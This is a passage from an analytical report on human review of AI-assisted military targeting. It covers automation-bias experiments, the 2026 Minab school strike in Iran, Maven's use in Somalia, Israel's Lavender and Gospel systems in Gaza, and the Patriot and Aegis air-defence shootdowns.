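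In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch short films while controlling a simulated remote weapon. A stranger appeared, sometimes armed and sometimes carrying a camera or phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct AI labels on the objects, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The cadets seemed to take hardly any notice of the labels, which made no statistically significant difference to their decisions, although the sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

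The cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer footage cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera, so most would have shot someone holding a camera. They needed help in the camera scenes, but a correct label did not noticeably improve their decisions. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may explain why they ignored the correct ones too.

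### Why reviewers trust too much or too little

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors when a system is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct recommendations, checking the next one seems like wasted effort. Suppose developers cut a system's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, and reviewers relax so much that they catch 30 per cent of errors instead of 80. The system then makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that reviewers miss falls only from 10 to 7 per 1,000 recommendations. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that speed and consistent performance make operators less questioning. They call the effect measurable but give no measurements.

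*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond less to a system that often raises false alarms. Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. In one experiment the paper cites, people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even when it was perfect on difficult ones. An officer who has watched software mistake a bus for a tank may therefore ignore it in fog, where it might identify targets better than she can.

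Workload and time pressure encourage people to rely on advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, respondents were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch their answers. Some of that increase was sensible, since they had less to go on themselves. Confidence in one's own ability reduces reliance on advice. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

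Bad recommendations are also harder to catch when they are rare. According to Smith and colleagues, people searching images stop sooner when targets are rare, and may also stop once they have found one. The same probably applies to people checking recommendations when only a few in a hundred are bad. In most of these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than that, so the results may overstate how alert reviewers would be.

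Calling the adviser an AI has no consistent effect on whether people accept its advice. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human guidance. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human, but preferred an AI to a human when both were still in training. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from Dutch cyber-security reports and disagreed more often with those labelled as coming from AI. The stakes and the person's own expertise probably matter more than the label.

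### Remedies

Warning people about AI errors seems to help, but only modestly. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People working alone misclassified that type 4 per cent of the time. With the AI's advice, the error rate was 35 per cent for people who had received no warning and 32 per cent for those who had. In a second phase, the rates were 24 per cent without a warning and 15 per cent with one. The standard deviation across participants in the first phase was close to 40 percentage points, which suggests that some people followed the bad advice nearly every time and others almost never. An armed force might therefore gain more from testing its reviewers individually than from warning all of them.

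It is harder to judge whether explanations help. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the difference between approval of human and AI recommendations. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, but higher approval is an improvement only if the additional strikes were sound. A persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation could do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In that review, the most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

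Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's can encourage independent checking. The aircraft test did this in every round, which may have made its participants harder to mislead than people who see the advice first. Neither version of the test included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A targeting screen that opens with a yellow box already drawn around a vehicle gives reviewers no chance to make their own judgment first. The Army War College team that clung to its software's plan had also consulted the software before working out its own plan.

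Another option is to display the system's uncertainty. The cadets responded to the description of the aid's testing, which suggests that military users would pay attention to such information. But that description applied to the whole system, and a reviewer needs to know which recommendations are doubtful. A confidence score for each recommendation helps only if low scores mark the likely errors.

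Adding a second reviewer could make checking much more effective, provided that the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 30 per cent of errors, and either can stop a recommendation, about 25 out of 50 errors pass instead of 35. If each catches 80 per cent, only two pass. Real pairs will do worse, because officers with the same training who look at the same screen are likely to miss the same errors. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may also simply agree with it. Two reviewers will also reject more good recommendations, since either can refuse one.

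Evidence from current AI agents suggests that checkers who look at different things complement each other. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and several agents through three laboratory experiments, in which the person caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' recorded errors. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no scientific sense. Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved at least two participants, human or AI. The study tracks only errors that somebody corrected, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. Its percentages are not values of d.

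Neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment tested a compulsory delay before approval. A delay would give a reviewer time to look at the original image or call another unit, but it would achieve nothing if the reviewer only waited for the button to become active. There may also be no time for a delay when a missile is incoming.

None of these remedies helps with options that the reviewer never sees. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice, from a workflow that has already removed the alternatives. The formula counts only errors in recommendations that reach a reviewer, so it leaves out the radar contact that the port's software discarded. The aircraft test could not measure such errors either, because it gave people no chance to correct a problem that the aid did not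 flag.

### From students and civilians to trained crews

In research on medical staff, experience gave people some protection from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among radiography students and by 4.8 points in the whole sample.

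The table applies the results to 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The figures for the aircraft test are the rough estimates given above. All the figures in the table come from tests in which errors were far more frequent.

| Reviewers and task | Share of errors caught | Errors that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | about 69% | about 16 |
| Young civilians, aircraft | about 34% | about 33 |
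| British civilians, faces | 55% | 22 |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 27 |
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 40 |

The groups in the table can't be ranked against each other because their tasks differed too much. The most experienced radiologists did worse than the cadets, but the radiologists had more possible answers to choose from and had just seen the AI get ten cases in a row right. That run of correct answers made their test closer to working with a trusted system than the aircraft test was. Within each task, people who were better at the work or had done it longer caught more errors, and this is the finding most likely to hold for military crews.

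Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty Americans formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four sessions, the last three with software that marked possible targets but missed some real ones and raised false alarms. Their accuracy with the software stayed steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a threat, so less reliable ratings matter even if accuracy holds up. The experiment can't show that the software protected participants from the effects of fatigue, because the only session without it took place while they were still alert.

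Senior officers' stated attitudes are weaker evidence. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about using AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, its precision was high, and humans kept some control. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military people defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that officers have sensible preferences, but a tired officer with many recommendations to check may not act on them.

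Trained crews differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could raise or lower d. They know their sensors and the local terrain, and they can ask a colleague or request another look. They also use the same system for months and work within a chain of command, which the experiments lacked. Their commander may want more strikes, and they can face blame for delay. Kahn and colleagues point out that a unit could instruct people, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error would come from the organisation even if no individual was biased.

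An armed force therefore has to measure d for its own crews on its own system. It could do this in exercises by planting known errors in a normal stream of recommendations, at a realistic rate and late in a long shift, along with good recommendations that look suspicious. Even 20 planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a crew that catches 30 per cent from one that catches 80 per cent, since the first would find about six and the second about sixteen.

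## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Reviewers' decisions in war cannot be checked against planted errors or an answer key, as they can in an experiment. When a reviewer approves a bad target, the mistake may never come to light, and the armed force that could trace it usually keeps its records secret. By official accounts, people approved the strikes in the American campaigns in Somalia and Iran and in Israel's war in Gaza. The public record of these campaigns comes mostly from journalists, casualty monitors, anonymous officials and a few reviewers who have described their work. It is patchy, but it is the best evidence of how much formal approval protects civilians in practice.

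### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's average was about one target every 86 seconds. This rate indicates how much checking the war required, but not how long anyone looked at each target, since many people can work in parallel and analysts had compiled much of the target list over years.

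Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures concern different tasks, neither of which he defined. The seconds might be the time software takes to pair a target with a weapon, and the hours the time several headquarters take to agree on a shared list. Neither figure shows how long people spent checking that a target matched its description in the record.

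He also told Congress that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. As evidence, he cited the number of targets struck, a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption. These figures measure activity, and his statement gives no figure for wrong targets, so it is unclear whether a faster system is producing more good strikes, more bad strikes or both.

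The number of targets is also a poor measure of progress in the war. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism applies more to command than to the software, which performed its assigned task. Governments choose a war's aims, and working through a target list faster does not help if airstrikes cannot achieve those aims.

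### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so any reconstruction of the strike depends on satellite images, witnesses and anonymous officials. These sources are consistent on most of the main steps.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that was once part of the base. Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The change was visible in satellite images. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances by early 2016 and, on Google Earth, an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

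American target records still listed the building as a military facility. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. These details come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting.

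The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, two years after the play area became visible, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody studied the pictures closely, or the people who did had no reason to suspect that part of a naval base had become a school.

In the last weeks before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed Central Command's staff for targets. The staff did not have time to update every entry, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. When the war began, they had not updated many lower-priority entries, including the one for the Minab site, and some of these entries were based on ten-year-old intelligence. 袁 (2026) gives this account in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary by the Chinese state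 news agency Xinhua of a CNN report based on three sources. A satellite image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

Both databases carried warnings to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Senior commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", as CNN's sources put it in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the commanders went ahead despite a correct warning from a machine.

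KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command then built the strike coordinates from the outdated information, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. "Target vetting", a review of the intelligence behind a target, could still have caught the error, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

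Reviewers would normally also have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. However, the database entry would have matched an old photograph, so a reviewer might have had no reason to request the comparison.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile cut the staff who looked for such sites at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction in 2022. Wes Bryant, who had led the office's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He told Associated Press that officials already knew the list was out of date. The false entry was older than the office, so the cuts did not create the mistake, but they removed one of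 the few groups that might have found it. Nobody can say whether the office would have reached Minab in time.

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and after the news arrived, teachers called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and drove to a supermarket, where he heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

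Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), but the Associated Press gives state media's total as 168. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, probably has the most reliable figures, because it spent months identifying victims by name. It identified 157, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168.

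### The unpublished inquiry

The American military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and their results pointed to American responsibility. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, a full review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation had replaced it. Another CNN source disputed this, saying that both could have gone ahead at once.

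The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. CNN's sources said the command had let only a handful of officers see them, even though the interviews might have helped those still choosing targets in Iran. The official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. That may be true, but officers could have been warned about old database entries before the final report.

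In June Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right", and President Trump said he had seen nothing to convince him that the United States was responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

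Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reliance on outdated intelligence shows that the attackers failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Whether AI was to blame

Many critics at first suspected AI of causing the school strike, partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic were then arguing in public over the military use of Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 18 March that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed target that people had listed long before. Albergotti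 adds that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

Bloomberg gave a different account in September. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told its reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline presents one of several causes as the Pentagon's conclusion. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

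Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating the origin of the error and the failure to catch it as one problem. As Albergotti's sources said, people left a false entry uncorrected for years. Software that relies on such an entry can mistake a school for a naval base and recommend it as a target without malfunctioning. Busy reviewers may then assume from the recommendation that somebody has checked the site, and AI makes this kind of human overreliance easier.

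It is still disputed whether Maven recommended the site or only displayed a target that Central Command had already chosen. The software had more influence on the decision if it recommended the site. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti describes its role as scanning and summarising documents. "Suggested" could mean anything from finding new targets to sorting an existing list. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that would not show how carefully the person checked the target.

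Maven may have helped cause the disaster by providing the speed its buyers wanted, even if the software introduced no errors. If the force could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, it would probably have chosen the missile launchers and aircraft whose records the analysts had just refreshed. Because it could strike 1,000, it went further down the list to entries that nobody had checked. No published finding confirms this explanation, but it fits the order in which the analysts reportedly worked.

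### Central Command's changes to targeting

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports these changes, citing a September 2026 Bloomberg article.

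More AI could help fix a problem that overreliance on AI reportedly made worse. Software is well suited to the tedious work of comparing thousands of old entries with recent images and public maps, both of which contained evidence of the school. A tool that searches for reasons not to strike also affects reviewers differently from one that only proposes targets. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

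The changes leave two of the causes in place. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry can survive after somebody flags it, as happened after the analyst's note in 2019. Commanders also overrode warnings in the old databases, so another alert will help only if somebody has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead. In addition, many civilian buildings have no website, business listing or painted playground for the new checks to find. If reviewers start treating a lack of flags as proof that a site is military, the checks could make them less careful about such buildings.

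Central Command could show whether the checks work by reporting how many planned targets they flagged and how many of those it removed. Lewis considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He said that "if you don't assess the effects", nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

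Maven's first image recognition models reached American special forces in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), written with Airwars, compares the group's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after that date. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

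| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19. A few especially deadly strikes could explain those 19, so the increase in deaths per strike is less certain than the increase in total deaths.

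The share of strikes that harmed civilians has the same weakness. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, as did about 31 of the later ones (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each. The new rules were in force for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, so that period isn't a clean baseline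 for the old rules either.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes. He writes that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He is right that the figures provide no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. They are also consistent with Maven making each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made strikes more dangerous. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures.

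The early models were inaccurate, which makes a large safety benefit unlikely. They detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi cites. He does not say that these figures apply to Somalia, and the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali footage, so performance there may have been better. Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are useful mainly for judging past strikes. *Maven's dawn*, the version of Shabibi (2026) published by Airwars, quotes Maven's integration lead calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

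The number of deaths depends on what the monitors count. The table's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole period since 2007. Its minimum is probably lower because it includes only strikes that the United States declared or likely carried out, while the table includes every alleged strike. In early 2020, US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes, according to The Intercept (2020), although the command's own documents recorded allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

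Africa Command declared at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Later comparisons will be harder without those estimates and assessments.

### Individual strikes linked to Maven

Journalists and officials have connected Maven to a few individual strikes, including one during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. While most American surveillance focused on his compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm, and said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

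If this account is correct, the software detected the vehicle accurately. It could not identify the people inside or their destination, and the commander had to judge both during a raid. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

American officials first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It isn't clear from the admission whether Maven had found the target near which he died.

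### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The evidence from Gaza, unlike that from the American cases, includes testimony from people who say they reviewed the targets. The testimony comes largely from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) and *‘Lavender’* (2024). His sources were unnamed current and former Israeli intelligence officers.

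Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 its new system produced 100 in one day. The army has said that Gospel makes recommendations to a human analyst, and that the aim is for each recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A high rate of agreement is reassuring only if the analysts make their own identification before they see Gospel's recommendation.

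According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and commanders could lower it when they wanted more targets. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. One source said that a broader definition of a militant began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

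About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They judged that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

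At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names were wrong. Confirming a target's sex catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman by mistake, so the check would miss nearly all cases in which it had confused a man with a militant of the same name.

The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. A sample of several hundred can give a fairly precise rate, but the staff checked the software's output against other intelligence judgments, which may also have been wrong. The figure also applied only to the threshold and definition in use at the time, and the army reportedly changed both. The number of deaths that followed from Lavender's errors remains unknown, because the list of 37,000 was not a list of people killed.

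Commanders made some of the most harmful choices themselves. Abraham's sources said that, in the first weeks, commanders allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They often struck suspects at home at night, using another program to signal when the person had arrived. Even an error-free Lavender would have led to a great many civilian deaths under those rules. Lavender made it possible to apply one such decision to thousands of people.

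The Israeli army disputed much of this. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military advantage and expected civilian harm.

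The Guardian then reported on a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new militants from the traits of known ones. That is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. He also said that people made the decisions, which fits the army's account of its procedures. Those procedures require an individual assessment, but this does not show that officers had time to make one, and the officers said they did not.

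The officers spoke anonymously and may not be typical, and some may have wanted to shift responsibility onto the machine or their superiors. But their accounts were detailed and broadly agreed, so at least some units probably worked this way for a time. The accounts don't establish how many units did or for how long.

The testimony also seems to contradict the experiments in which Israeli military personnel were sceptical of a targeting program. This may be because the participants in those experiments decided for themselves how much to trust the software, whereas Abraham's sources said their superiors had approved Lavender's output and wanted a steady supply of targets.

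### Single cases and before-and-after counts

The Minab strike shows that a person can approve a target that nobody has checked against current intelligence. It also shows in some detail how an error can survive several reviews, but one case can't show how often this happens. If Minab was the only strike on a wrongly identified site among 13,000 targets, the error rate was below one in 10,000. If one target in a hundred was wrong, there were 130 such strikes, and nearly all of them remain unknown.

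The known cases are unrepresentative because some strikes get much more publicity than others. A collapsed school with more than 150 dead attracts satellite analysts, reporters and a UN mission, while a mistaken strike on a parked lorry may go unnoticed. When an analyst removes a clinic from a target list, there is no strike for outsiders to investigate, so they can count some of the errors that reviewers missed but almost none of those that reviewers caught.

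Before-and-after counts include more than the famous cases and can show whether total harm rose. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need a comparison in which the rules were the same and only the software differed, such as with a country where Trump loosened the rules at about the same time but Maven was not yet in use. Parts of Yemen received the same "active hostilities" designation in 2017, but the wars differed in many other ways, and the public does not know exactly where and when American forces used Maven.

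The armed forces could assess AI-assisted targeting much better than the public record allows, using data they probably already hold. Targeting software can log who approved a target, when they opened it and which images they viewed. The armed forces could match those logs with later findings of civilian harm and compare strikes made with and without AI recommendations under the same rules. This would show whether the recommendations changed the error rate and whether longer reviews caught more mistakes. Investigators would have to examine a random sample of strikes as well as those that drew complaints, or the results would have the same bias as the public record.

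## Weapons and drones that carry out attacks themselves

Air-defence crews stopped approving every shot at some threats decades ago because incoming missiles left too little time. They have the longest experience with weapons that fire unless someone stops them. The use of drones in Ukraine has since added much more experience, but it is poorly documented.

### Why air defences became automatic

A ship's radar cannot detect objects hidden below the horizon. If its antenna stands 20 metres above the water, it can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one flying three times as fast covers it in half a minute. The crew has to detect the missile, identify it and launch an interceptor early enough to destroy it at a safe distance. If ten missiles arrive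 together, a crew that approves each shot separately will probably run out of time.

Armies faced the same problem with ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that engagements with these missiles are too fast and complex for people to take part in each step. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years.

Patriot's automatic mode, which needs no approval for each shot, came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war a government would tolerate a wasted or mistaken shot. Patriot works much lower, among friendly fighters, drones and cruise missiles. Hawley calls its software "brittle" in that setting, meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army at first instructed crews not to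 use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after it seemed to work against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, while giving crews less training and assigning less experienced people to them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew shot down the jet, killing both airmen.

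Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the jet, killing the pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

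The false track, the automatic setting and an ambiguous order were all necessary for the F/A-18 shootdown. The standby arrangement was a safety measure, but it turned a routine preparation into a command to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley disagreed, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

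That training relied on "rote drills", which the board itself criticised, and it taught crews to trust the system. The general in charge of air defence artillery, Michael Vane, later worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He also described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. In the review formula, the share of errors such a crew catches is close to zero. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in being proved right, but one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

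Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, though the software may have mistaken only a tiny fraction of the friendly aircraft it tracked for missiles. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew thousands of missions. If friendly aircraft passed through Patriot coverage 20,000 times, for example, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in 10,000. When real targets are rare, false alarms can account for a large share of the shots even if they occur at a very low rate.

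After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

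### Automatic fire on Aegis ships

Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", but US Navy crews delegate more selectively with Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar to its missiles. Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that Aegis crews write "doctrine statements" in advance, which are rules for how the system should respond to objects based on characteristics such as speed, height and direction. Settings range from manual control to Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at anything that matches a rule unless somebody intervenes. A captain can therefore let the system deal with fast, low-flying missiles and still require a person's approval for aircraft. A key in the ship's control room can also block all firing.

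This is a better way to delegate, because officers have to consider beforehand what the machine may attack and under what conditions. It is harder to show that it has produced fewer errors, because crews seldom turn on the most automatic setting and it has had few chances to go wrong. Careful rules for automatic fire also do not protect against a crew that misreads its screens. People made the decision in the worst Aegis accident, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea.

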